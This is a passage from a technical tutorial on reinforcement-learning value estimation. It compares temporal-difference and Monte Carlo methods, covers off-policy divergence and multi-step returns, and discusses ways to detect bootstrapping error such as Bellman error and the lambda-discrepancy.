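Suppose the two points' coordinates are so close that the model has to give both the same value. If one is worth 1 and the other 0, and the policy visits them equally often, both methods predict 1/2 for each. Consider a distant state on the worthless side, from which the policy always walks to the worthless point by the wall. The model can represent this state's value correctly. Every return from there is 0, so Monte Carlo predicts 0. Without discounting, TD(0) trains the prediction toward 1/2, the value the model gives the point by the wall. Even with a discount of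 0.99 and a walk of 100 steps, the prediction is still 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues (2019) studied this effect, which they call *leakage*, in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates*. One of their maps has two rooms completely separated by a wall, with a reward in only one of them. A network trained on Monte Carlo returns overestimated the values in a narrow strip just beyond the wall, while the same kind of network trained by TD(0) overestimated them across much more of the room without the reward.

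TD can still be the better choice when there is leakage. Penedones and colleagues also analysed a process that branches into $k$ states, passes through one of two intermediate states, and then reaches a common last state with a noisy reward. With a separate value for every state, pooling makes TD's variance at the $k$ states $k$ times smaller than Monte Carlo's. They then prevented the model from representing the value of one intermediate state. For example, suppose $k=10$, the reward has a variance of 1, and the prediction at that intermediate state is stuck 0.5 too high. After $n$ episodes, the mean squared error for a state leading there is about $10/n$ with Monte Carlo and 0.25 with TD. TD is more accurate until about 40 episodes and less accurate afterwards. The simulations of this process followed the same pattern.

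Most of their map experiments did too. These used six maps and a policy that took fixed-size steps in random directions. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 50 units, and learned from 5 to 100 episodes. TD was usually more accurate with few episodes and Monte Carlo with many, especially on the maps with strong leakage.

These results suggested choosing the target separately for each state. Their method, *Adaptive TD*, first trains a small group of networks on Monte Carlo returns. If $m$ networks predict an average of $\bar v$ for a state, with a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma$, the method accepts TD targets within

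$$\bar v\pm z\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac1m}$$

where $z$ comes from Student's t-distribution. Inside this interval, the TD target is used as usual. Outside it, the midpoint $\bar v$ replaces it. Penedones and colleagues used three networks and a 95% level, which makes the interval about five standard deviations wide on each side, so the TD target has to be a long way off before the method rejects it.

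On the maps, Adaptive TD benefited from bootstrapping with few episodes and stayed close to Monte Carlo with many. After training on 50 episodes, it rejected TD targets mainly next to walls. In Mountain Car, a simulated task of driving up a steep hill, Monte Carlo consistently beat TD, and Adaptive TD did well at all data sizes.

On four Atari games, by contrast, TD did well at every data size from 5 to 200 episodes, while a single Monte Carlo network did poorly. Adaptive TD performed similarly to TD, perhaps because its intervals were so wide that it accepted nearly every TD target. Penedones and colleagues suggest that with inputs as large as video frames, Monte Carlo may need an extremely large number of episodes to overtake TD.

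The intervals are also the method's weak point, because all three networks learn from the same episodes and have the same limitations, so they can produce similar wrong values. If the interval then excludes the true value, the method rejects correct TD targets and trains the prediction toward the interval's midpoint, which is wrong.

### When the data come from another policy

The errors so far have been large but finite. A bootstrapped estimate can also grow without limit if learning is *off-policy*, meaning that the data come from a different policy from the one being evaluated. The data may then contain states in proportions that the evaluated policy would never produce.

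*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a two-state example. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0 and the discount is 0.99, so both true values are 0. The model has one weight $w$ and one feature, which is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so it predicts values of $w$ and $2w$. It can represent the true values exactly with $w=0$.

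An update from state 1 changes the weight to

$$w+\alpha\,[0.99\times2w-w]=w\,(1+0.98\alpha)$$

If $w$ is 1, the target for state 1 is 1.98. Raising $w$ toward that target also raises the prediction for state 2, and therefore the next target. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and after 100 updates it is about 11,500.

Updates from state 2 work in the other direction, because there the target is 1% below the prediction, but they are much weaker. If a fraction $q$ of the updates come from state 1, the average change in $w$ per update is

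$$\alpha w\,[0.98q-0.04(1-q)]$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above about 3.9%. A process that runs on its own leaves state 1 after one step and never comes back, so in the long run $q$ is zero and $w$ converges to 0. Data that start again from state 1 more than about once in every 25 steps make it diverge.

We can see where the convergence proof breaks down. With equal numbers of updates from each state, the backup turns the predictions $(w,2w)$ into $(1.98w,1.98w)$. The nearest predictions that the model can represent have a weight of

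$$\frac{1\times1.98w+2\times1.98w}{1^2+2^2}=1.188w$$

so a backup followed by a projection makes the error 19% larger. The backup still brings predictions closer together when the distance uses the process's own visit frequencies, but the projection now uses the frequencies in the data, and the two guarantees no longer combine. Monte Carlo has no such problem here, because every return is 0 and the regression gives $w=0$ at once. (When the two policies choose different actions, Monte Carlo also has to reweight the returns by importance sampling, and over long episodes this can add a great deal of variance.)

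The best-known example of divergence is from Baird in 1995. In its six-state version, five outer states all lead to one inner state under the policy being evaluated, and all six states appear equally often in the data. The weights of a linear model then grow without bound. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that, for any sampling distribution chosen without regard to how the process moves, there is a process and a feature that make TD(0) diverge.

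Sutton and Barto later named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses it to explain why Tesauro's TD-Gammon succeeded where Baird's example failed. TD-Gammon bootstrapped with a neural network, but it learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating. The survey adds that any two of the three ingredients are safe together. This is true for linear models, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built a nonlinear model that diverged even with on-policy data. The values it could represent formed a spiral, and they called it somewhat contrived. They left open whether an ordinary neural network could also diverge.

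### Which errors can another method avoid?

Least-squares TD would not diverge in the two-state example. It solves the equation for $w$ directly and gets 0 for almost any $q$. But near the point where the average change in $w$ switches sign, the equation is almost singular, and a tiny approximation error has an enormous effect. Suppose that leaving state 1 earns a reward of 0.01, so the true values are 0.01 and 0, and that 4% of the data come from state 1. The best fit has a weight of about 0.0001. Least-squares TD gives

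$$w=\frac{0.04\times0.01}{-0.04\times0.98+0.96\times0.04}=-0.5$$

and predicts −1 for state 2. Its weighted error is about 500 times that of the best fit.

Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, asked how much of this amplification any method could avoid. They compared an estimator's error with that of the best linear fit, given unlimited data consisting of single transitions. For least-squares TD, the ratio is at most

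$$\sqrt{1+\left(\gamma\,\frac{\|\Pi_\mu P\|_\mu}{\sigma_{\min}}\right)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of states in the data. The numerator is large when states in the data lead to states that are rare or missing there. The denominator measures how far the equation for the weights is from being singular, after rescaling the features.

They proved that both quantities are unavoidable in general. Suppose all the data come from one state, which leads to another state whose reward is unknown. The first state's value depends on that reward, so no calculation can recover it. They also constructed problems with a finite numerator and a zero denominator in which every estimator could still be arbitrarily bad. When the ratio is large, no method can improve on the least-squares TD guarantee by more than a constant factor, even if it can tell all the states apart.

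This changes if the data cover every state and the learner can identify each one. With unlimited data, the learner can then work out the true values and fit the model to them, so the best possible ratio is 1. This applies to the two-state example, where a learner could estimate the two values separately. The best possible ratio is also 1 when the data come from the policy being evaluated, so the $\sqrt N$ penalty in the constant-fit chain comes from using TD(0), and Monte Carlo avoids it.

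Amortila and colleagues also considered a learner that receives only the features and has data from every state. For the largest error at any state, the best guarantee is a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 at a discount of 0.99. The method that achieves this assigns a separate value to each distinct list of features and solves the resulting averaged process, the same kind of fictitious process that TD(0) solves under aliasing. This method can be far more accurate than least-squares TD when the equation for the weights is nearly singular, but it needs enough data for every distinct list.

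### What practitioners do about divergence

Deep Q-networks combine all three parts of the deadly triad and usually rely on two devices to keep training under control. *Experience replay* stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them, so successive updates are less alike. A *target network* is a copy of the value network that supplies the predictions in the targets. It stays fixed for a while, so raising a prediction doesn't immediately raise its own target. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these devices made training stable enough in practice but did not remove the underlying instability.

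The two-state example shows that a target network does not fully solve the problem. If the target network stays fixed until the regression has converged, and the two states are equally common in the data, each refresh multiplies $w$ by 1.188, so the weight still diverges, but more slowly.

Capping the predictions stops the growth, but a large error can remain even when training is stable. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of linear Q-learning with a target network and truncated estimates that is provably stable, up to a function approximation error. In the two-state example, suppose the target network's predictions are capped at 1. Starting from any positive weight, $w$ grows until the prediction for state 2 reaches the cap. Both targets are then 0.99, and $w$ settles at 0.594. The capped predictions are 0.594 and 1, while the true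 values are both 0.

Another approach is to change what the learner minimizes. Baird proposed *residual gradient* methods, which reduce the squared difference between each prediction and its expected target by adjusting both. These methods converge even on off-policy data, but to a different fixed point. Bertsekas independently proposed a similar rule and tried it on his 50-state chain. In the version where TD(0) gave a weight of −0.96, the new rule gave 0, which is better but still far from Monte Carlo's 0.94. When transitions are random, the rule also needs two independent samples of the next state from the same state. A simulator can supply both, but a record of real events usually has only one.

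## How far ahead should an estimate look before it trusts a prediction?

A learner can limit the error from one-step targets and still bootstrap by using an n-step target or a lambda-return. These use more observed rewards before relying on a prediction. Each extra step reduces the prediction's share of the target, and with it the inherited error, but adds the randomness of another step.

### The price of looking further

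Kearns and Singh (2000), in *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, put this trade-off into a formula. They write $k$ for the number of steps in the target, which leaves $n$ free for the number of episodes. Learning goes in phases. In each phase, the learner gets $n$ fresh episodes from every state and sets the state's value to the average of $n$ targets, each made of $k$ observed rewards and the previous phase's prediction for the state reached. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the Markov property holds. If $\Delta_t$ is the largest error at any state after phase $t$, their bound is

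$$\Delta_t\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;\gamma^k\,\Delta_{t-1}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The square root bounds how far the average of $n$ rewards is from its expectation, and the fraction in front is the total weight of $k$ discounted rewards. Their product is the noise term, which grows with $k$. In the other term, the prediction $k$ steps ahead is wrong by at most $\Delta_{t-1}$, and discounting reduces that error to at most $\gamma^k\Delta_{t-1}$, which shrinks as $k$ grows.

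Starting from an error of 1 and applying the bound $t$ times gives

$$\Delta_t\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma^{kt}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;\gamma^{kt}$$

With the settings that Kearns and Singh plotted ($\gamma=0.9$, $n=3{,}000$, $\delta=0.1$), the bound comes to the following.

| Steps of lookahead, $k$ | After 1 phase | After 5 phases | After 20 phases | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
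| 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The error bound falls quickly with a long lookahead but then levels off, while a short lookahead lowers it slowly but eventually further, so it helps to change $k$ during learning. Choosing the $k$ with the lowest bound at each phase gives 22, 7, 4, 3, 2, 2, and then 1 from the seventh phase on. After five phases, this schedule brings the bound to 0.63, compared with 0.65 for the best fixed $k$. The early predictions are little better than guesses, so the learner loses nothing by replacing them with noisy rewards. By the seventh phase, the predictions are based on thousands of episodes.

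Kearns and Singh tested this on a ring of five states. At each step the process moves one place clockwise with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays put, and two neighbouring states give rewards of +1 and −1. With 40 episodes per state in each phase and a discount of 0.98, larger values of $k$ again led to faster progress and a worse final error. A schedule of decreasing $k$ beat every fixed $k$ from 1 to 100, but they computed it from the measured errors, which requires knowing the true values. Earlier, in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, Singh and Dayan (1996) had calculated exact bias and variance curves for particular chains, which showed how sensitive TD is to the step size and to $\lambda$.

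The bound needs a correction because the proof sketch accounts for the noise in the $k$ rewards but not the noise in which states the episodes reach after $k$ steps. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or to one that gives −1 at every step forever. At a discount of 0.9, those two states have values of 10 and −10. Even if every prediction is correct, the one-step estimate for the starting state has a standard error of $9/\sqrt{3{,}000}=0.16$, but the formula allows an error of only 0.048.

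The trade-off survives the correction. When the predictions are correct, the variance of a $k$-step target is the sum of the first $k$ one-step variances,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{2i}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2(S_{t+i})\mid S_t=s\right]$$

where $\sigma^2(s')$ is now the variance of $R_{t+1}+\gamma v(S_{t+1})$ on leaving $s'$. Adding a step can't reduce this sum. How much it adds depends on the process, and in the example just given it adds nothing, because all the luck is in the first step. The exact figures in the table therefore matter less than their pattern.

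For the lambda-return, the share of the old error that survives an update is

$$\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the share of the prediction's error that remains in the target is 0.83, about the same as for an 18-step target. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses this share and the target's variance to analyse TD with a linear model.

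A learner can also use several lookaheads at once. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) splits the value into parts with different discounts, so each part can have its own lookahead. Under a bound like Kearns and Singh's, this can reduce noise, but the long-range estimate may inherit error from all the shorter-range ones.

### When every backup adds an error

The falling schedule makes sense if the predictions keep getting better. With aliasing or approximation error, they stop improving before they are right.

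Suppose that each backup adds an error of at most $e$, however much data there is. If $E$ is the largest total error that can persist, then $E=e+\gamma^kE$, so

$$E=\frac{e}{1-\gamma^k}$$

At a discount of 0.99, this is $100e$ for $k=1$, about $10.5e$ for $k=10$ and about $1.6e$ for $k=100$. The total gets this large only if the errors all have the same sign. But a learner that follows the schedule down to $k=1$ ends at the value of $k$ with the largest multiplier on $e$.

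Doing the same sum for the lambda-return gives $e(1-\gamma\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$, in which the multiplier is the original Tsitsiklis and Van Roy factor.

The effect on the best lookahead can be large. Take the settings of the table again and let each backup add an error of 0.05. In the long run the bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{e}{1-\gamma^k}$$

The added error raises the best long-run choice from $k=1$, whatever the number of episodes, to $k=6$. With a hundred times as many episodes in each phase, the noise is ten times smaller but the added error is still 0.05, so the best $k$ rises to about 31. Because of the gap in the noise term, only the direction of the change is reliable. A learner with a correct model can rely on its predictions more as it gathers data, whereas one with a faulty model should end up relying on them less.

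In practice $e$ also depends on $k$, because a ten-step target may extend past the point where the state loses information or stop just short of it.

### How much memory does a given lambda have?

In the T-maze, the true values are 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red, and the junction was six steps from the coloured square. If the distance is $d$ steps instead, the learner still values both the corridor and the junction at 1/2, for any $d$ and any $\lambda$.

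At the junction, the episode ends with the next step, so the lambda-return is simply the reward. In blue episodes its average is 2/3, or 1/2 + 1/6. One square earlier, the learner mixes its own prediction, with weight $1-\lambda$, and the lambda-return from the junction, with weight $\lambda$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\tfrac12+\lambda\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac16\right)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\lambda}{6}$$

Each further step back multiplies the excess over 1/2 by another $\lambda$. After $d$ steps, the estimate for the blue square is

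$$V_\lambda(\text{blue})=\frac12+\frac{\lambda^d}{6}$$

| $\lambda$ | 11 steps to the junction | 100 steps to the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.595 | 0.501 |
| 0.99 | 0.649 | 0.561 |
| 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.651 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At 11 steps, $\lambda=0.95$ keeps 57% of the difference the colour makes. At 100 steps it keeps 0.6%, and the estimate is nearly the same as TD(0)'s. Keeping half the difference requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.94 at 11 steps, 0.993 at 100 and 0.9993 at 1,000. Every $\lambda$ below 1 loses nearly all of the difference if the corridor is long enough, which is why some training methods for language models raise $\lambda$ with the length of the answer.

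A fixed number of steps has a sharper cutoff. If the junction is 100 steps from the blue square, a 100-step target from that square uses the junction's value of 1/2, while a 101-step target includes the reward and gives 2/3.

With a table of separate values, the lambda-return ranks the two colours as reliably as Monte Carlo does for any $\lambda$ above 0. Both colours use the same predictions for the corridor and the junction, so these cancel from the comparison and leave $\lambda^d$ times the Monte Carlo difference, noise included. But at 100 steps and $\lambda=0.95$, the gap between the colours is about 0.002 instead of 0.333, and a neural network's fitting error could easily hide it.

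### Lookahead in a first-person maze

In *TD or not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) varied the lookahead in deep reinforcement learning while keeping the rest of the software the same. In most of their tasks, the agent saw a three-dimensional maze in first person. Its health declined steadily, and it earned a reward of 1 for each health kit it picked up. Each agent trained for 60 million steps.

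An n-step form of Q-learning performed best with a lookahead of twenty steps on two versions of this task and on a combat task. Performance fell with shorter or longer lookaheads.

*Finite-horizon Monte Carlo* doesn't bootstrap. It limits noise by predicting the total reward over a fixed number of steps, up to 32, and ignoring everything later. On the basic task, it came within 4% of the 20-step methods. With the change in health as the reward instead, which is noisier, its score changed by no more than 1%, while the scores of the bootstrapped methods fell considerably, especially with five-step targets.

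Delaying the reward also hurt short lookahead most. When the reward arrived two steps after the agent touched the kit, the finite-horizon and 20-step methods lost 8–12% of their score, while the five-step methods lost 30–40%. With an eight-step delay, the five-step agents could hardly survive to the end of an episode, though the others also lost 30–70%. The T-maze suggests this happened because the agents received only the current image and their current health, neither of which shows that a reward is coming. A five-step target that starts when the agent touches the kit therefore ends in a state where the agent's inputs don't show that it touched the kit.

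A finite horizon can hurt performance. In a version where the episode ended with the first kit, the finite-horizon method scored 43.3, while 20-step Q-learning scored 75.9 and five-step Q-learning scored 74.3. In small grid worlds, where the agent received the exact positions of everything, five-step targets did better than both 20-step targets and the finite-horizon method.

Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to perception. A network has to learn what matters in an image, and observed rewards are a more reliable signal for this than its own predictions. To test this explanation, they trained two networks to predict values in the combat task, froze the layers that process the image, and retrained the rest. Agents with image layers from finite-horizon training scored 31.8 and 35.2, depending on how the upper layers were retrained, while those with image layers from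 20-step training scored 18.0 and 19.9.

This is good evidence that bootstrapped targets train perception poorly. The grid worlds are weaker evidence because they differ from the maze both in how hard the input is to interpret and in how much information it leaves out. The scores also measure how well the agents act, not how accurate their value estimates are.

### A billion steps of robot data

If the problem with short lookahead is inherited error, a larger data set shouldn't fix it. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed data set.

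One experiment compared deep Q-networks trained with one-step and 64-step targets on simulated combination locks. Each lock is a row of $H$ states, with $H$ ranging from 256 to 4,096, and each state has one correct action out of two. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end. Each method was trained on the kind of data that suited it best.

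As the lock got longer, the one-step network's success rate fell faster than the 64-step network's. Both networks had similar TD errors, so their predictions agreed about equally well with their own targets. But the one-step network's predictions were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Small errors of the same sign add up when there is no discount. On the longest lock, the value of the first state depends on a chain of about 4,096 predictions with one-step targets and about 64 with 64-step targets.

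The lock has no aliasing and its transitions are deterministic, so neither missing information nor luck explains the result. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower updates of the target network gave little or no improvement. The result probably comes from the small error that training leaves in every fit. The $e$ in the formula can therefore come from imperfect optimization even when the state is complete and the network is large enough.

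Park and colleagues then tested four standard methods on four simulated robot tasks, such as moving eight cubes into place or steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, about a thousand times the usual amount, from scripts that moved around or handled objects at random. All four methods failed completely on the eight cubes, and none solved all four tasks. An actor-critic method with one-step targets did best on easier versions of the tasks. Enlarging its networks to 591 million parameters, 35 times the default, helped on some tasks but was not enough to master them.

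The same method performed substantially better on several tasks when it was switched to 25-step or 50-step targets, with the networks and the rest of the training unchanged. At the discount of 0.999 used in those experiments, the worst-case multiplier on $e$ falls from 1,000 for one-step targets to about 20 for 50-step targets.

Longer targets did not help everywhere. On the eight-cube task, the multi-step method still had a success rate of 0% after a million gradient steps, even with all billion transitions. At that point, a method that only imitated the data, but chose an intermediate goal before choosing its actions, had reached 20%. SHARSA, the paper's own method, had also reached 20%. It adds multi-step value learning to the same division into goals and actions. The gain on that task came from making the policy easier to learn, and there was no sign that the longer targets contributed.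 Only SHARSA's variants made real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four.

Longer targets shorten the chain of predictions and include more of the actions that happen to be in the data. The comparison on the robot tasks also can't separate the effects of these two changes on what the critic learns. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume the data are close to optimal over short stretches. If a robot makes a good move and then wastes 49 steps, a 50-step target counts the wasted time against the good move, while a one-step target does not.

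## Can the data reveal that a bootstrapped estimate is systematically wrong?

In the combination-lock experiment, the two networks had similar TD errors, although one was far less accurate than the other. TD error is a poor measure of accuracy, even though it is a natural first check because bootstrapping methods are designed to reduce it.

### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

The *Bellman error* of a prediction is its distance from its own expected one-step target, and the *value error* is its distance from the true value:

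$$\epsilon(s)=V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})\mid S_t=s],\qquad \Delta(s)=V(s)-v(s)$$

The true values have no Bellman error, so subtracting their equation leaves

$$\epsilon(s)=\Delta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(S_{t+1})\mid S_t=s]$$

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same Bellman error can accompany very different value errors. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and every prediction is 100 too high. Each target is then 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. If the predictions are instead wrong by 1 in random directions, the average size of the Bellman error is also 1. At this discount, the average value error over the states and actions the policy visits can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 times the average Bellman error.

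Missing data makes systematic error harder to detect. Suppose all rewards are 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and the data contain a single transition, from state 1 to state 2. Predictions of 99 for state 1 and 100 for state 2 then have no Bellman error on the data, although both true values are 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions for five simulated robots using methods including Baird's, which minimizes the Bellman error directly, and ordinary bootstrapping with a target network. On the noisiest data for the humanoid robot, Baird's method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error equal to 63% of the average true value. Ordinary bootstrapping had a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10%, and it was more accurate than Baird's method on every off-policy data set. Even with a million off-policy transitions, Baird's method had the lowest Bellman error and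 typically the highest value error. The Bellman error is more useful for comparing value functions trained by the same method on the policy's own data, where the study found that it correlated strongly with value error.

Under aliasing, a table of values learned by batch TD(0) passes this check automatically, because batch TD(0) stops only when the TD errors at each observation average zero. When the truck from depot A always misses the vans, the TD errors average zero at both the depot and the hub, even though TD(0) greatly overestimates the depot's value.

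### Checking predictions against new returns

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the value error by running the policy in a simulator and recording the returns. Without a simulator, a learner can keep some episodes out of training and compare its predictions with the returns from those episodes. This check doesn't need the Markov property, but it needs complete episodes from the policy being evaluated, and often many of them.

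In the web shop, TD estimates the value of design 37 as 0.00503, but the true value is 0.0080. The average return of $n$ held-out visitors to that design has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.00794/n}$, so the gap is twice the standard error when $n$ is about 3,600.

The shop also has to break the returns down by design, because TD's predictions are correct when averaged over all visitors. TD underestimates design 37 by 0.00297 and overestimates each of the other 99 designs by 0.00003, so the errors cancel exactly.

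The mean squared error on held-out returns can rank two sets of predictions, but it is not very sensitive. It equals the squared value error plus the variance of the returns. For design 37, the variance is 0.00794, and TD's bias adds only 0.000009, or about 0.1%.

### Comparing two lambdas

Allen and colleagues proposed a check that uses the training data and needs no knowledge of the hidden state. The learner estimates values twice, with different settings of $\lambda$, and measures how far apart the answers are. They call this distance the *lambda-discrepancy*:

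$$\Lambda=\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q^{\lambda_1}(o,a)-Q^{\lambda_2}(o,a)\right)^2\right]\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $Q^{\lambda}(o,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ after observation $o$ and then following the policy. The expectation is over the observations and actions the policy produces. Other distance measures also work if they give some weight to every observation and action the agent can reach.

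In the T-maze with five corridor squares, the estimates for $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ differ by 1/6 at the coloured square and agree at the other six steps. The discrepancy is therefore $\sqrt{(1/36)/7}=0.063$.

With these two settings, a table of values and unlimited data, the gap at an observation equals the systematic error that aliasing causes there. It also equals the average sum of the TD errors that follow. For a parcel from depot A, the TD error averages 0 on the way to the hub and −3/4 at the hub, so the Monte Carlo estimate is 3/4 below the TD estimate.

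Allen and colleagues proved that if the observations are Markov, the discrepancy is zero for every policy and every pair of lambdas. They also proved that if one policy has a non-zero discrepancy for a given pair, then almost every policy does. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy with randomly drawn action probabilities has zero probability of being one. The proof uses the fact that the difference between the two estimates is an analytic function of the action probabilities, meaning a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that is non-zero somewhere is non-zero almost everywhere.

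In the T-maze, if the policy goes up at the junction with probability $p$, the gap at the coloured squares is $|p-\tfrac12|$. The theorem's only exception here is $p=1/2$, where the gap is zero, but that is the policy of choosing at random, which is a common way to collect a first batch of data. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the gap, which is only 0.01 at $p=0.51$.

The choice of lambdas also matters, because two estimates with lambdas below 0.95 could agree closely and both be badly wrong. When the junction is 100 steps from the coloured square, the estimates for $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.95$ differ by only 0.001, while those for 0.95 and 1 differ by 0.166. In a control problem analysed in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), the harm from bootstrapping hardly changes up to $\lambda=0.95$ and then disappears by about 0.99.

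### A hidden state that leaves no gap

The discrepancy can be zero for every policy even when the observations leave out something important. Allen and colleagues give the *parity check* as an example. The agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then a white junction where it must go up or down. All four colour pairs are equally likely. Up is correct after red then pink or blue then cyan, and down is correct after the other two pairs.

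Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. Red alone doesn't indicate which turn is correct, because pink and cyan are equally likely to follow, and the second colour is just as uninformative without the first. The average return from every observation is therefore 0 under any policy that uses only the current observation, and every $\lambda$ gives that estimate.

The bootstrapped values are correct here, and no prediction from the current colour alone could do better. But an agent with memory could make the correct turn every time, and a discrepancy of zero doesn't show this.

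Suppose the agent now has one bit of memory, which holds the first colour, and goes up with probability 2/3. When it sees pink after starting on red, up is correct, so the average return is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and Monte Carlo learns this value. At the junction, the agent remembers red but no longer knows the second colour, so the average return there is still 0. TD(0) passes that 0 back to the pink square, so the two methods' estimates for that square differ by 1/3.

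Allen and colleagues found that almost any randomly generated one-bit memory exposed a discrepancy, as did small changes to the starting probabilities. If the observations are Markov, adding memory creates no discrepancy, so trying a few random memories is an easy extra check.

### Training a memory to close the gap

Allen and colleagues first tested how the discrepancy changes with the amount of aliasing. In the T-maze, they replaced the agent's exact position with an ambiguous observation some fraction of the time, either in the corridor, at the junction, or in both. In each case, the discrepancy was zero with exact positions and grew with the amount of aliasing.

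They then used the discrepancy to train memories for small, standard problems with hidden states. For each problem, they generated 100 random policies and picked the one with the largest discrepancy. They adjusted a memory by gradient descent to reduce that discrepancy, then trained a policy to use the memory. The resulting policies earned more than policies without memory. However, these calculations used the exact probabilities of each environment, so they show that the discrepancy is a useful training signal when there is no sampling noise.

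The larger experiments used sampled data and neural networks. The agent had a *recurrent* network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training policies. Allen and colleagues gave it two value predictions with different lambdas and added the squared difference between them to the training loss. They compared it with ordinary recurrent PPO and with PPO without memory, running each agent 30 times on four tasks:

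- *Battleship*, where the agent learns only whether its last shot was a hit
- *PacMan* with short-range sensors
- two sizes of *RockSample*, where a rover uses an unreliable sensor to decide which rocks to collect

With the extra loss, agents learned significantly faster and performed better at the end of training on all four. In the larger RockSample, the other agents learned to leave the map immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. On the small problems, recurrent PPO was already close to optimal, and the extra loss made no difference.

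A second value prediction alone doesn't explain the gains, because tuning never selected a version without the discrepancy loss. But the tuning favoured the new agent, since its settings were chosen from up to 400 combinations, compared with 20 for recurrent PPO. The experiments also don't show that the measured difference is a reliable test. The theorems are about estimates that have settled, while the loss compares two predictions that are still changing. Allen and colleagues say future work should investigate why the loss works so well.

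### When is a gap larger than chance?

On a finite batch, the two estimates almost always differ somewhat, even if the observations are Markov. In the eight episodes, they differ by 3/4 at A, which was visited only once. If a parcel's origin makes no difference, the parcel from A was equally likely to be any of the eight. Two of the eight were late, so A's parcel had a one in four chance of being late, which makes a gap this large unsurprising.

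Suppose instead that there are 80 parcels, ten of them from A. All ten are late, as are ten of the other 70. If ten of the 80 parcels were picked at random, the chance that all ten would be late is about one in nine million. The gap is still 3/4, but it is now strong evidence that origin matters.

In more complicated processes, the learner can generate many artificial data sets from the fitted Markov model and compute both estimates on each one to see how large a gap to expect when the Markov property holds. The learner should train both estimates until they stop changing, because TD(0) can need many passes to carry an outcome back to earlier states. One of the lambdas should be 1 or close to it. The threshold also has to allow for the number of comparisons. With 100 web designs and the usual 5% level, about five will exceed the threshold by chance.

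Even a well-calibrated test may detect the error late. For design 37, Monte Carlo becomes more accurate than TD at about 870 visitors per design. At that point the true gap between the two estimates is only about one standard error of the measured gap, because the variance that TD saves is close to the variance of the measured gap. A test at the 5% level would detect the gap only about one time in six. The gap reaches two standard errors at about 3,300 visitors. A shop that wants the more accurate estimate should therefore consider switching to Monte Carlo before the evidence is statistically significant.

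A significant gap doesn't show what caused it either. In the 100-state chain fitted with a single constant, TD(0) and Monte Carlo differ by 0.99 because of approximation error alone. To find the cause, the learner can try a richer model and a longer history separately and see which closes the gap.

Two estimates can also agree because they share an error. Both methods predicted 1/2 at the two points on opposite sides of a wall, so comparing their predictions would not reveal the error, but held-out returns from each point would.

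### Testing the Markov property directly

Another approach is to test whether the past helps predict what happens next. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed what they believed was the first valid statistical test of this for sequential decisions.

Let $X_t$ be the observation and action at step $t$, and let $f$ and $g$ be any two functions. Their test uses the fact that in a Markov process, if the actions depend only on the current observation,

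$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\{f(S_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[f(S_{t+1})\mid X_t]\big\}\big\{g(X_{t-1})-\mathbb{E}[g(X_{t-1})\mid X_t]\big\}\Big]=0$$

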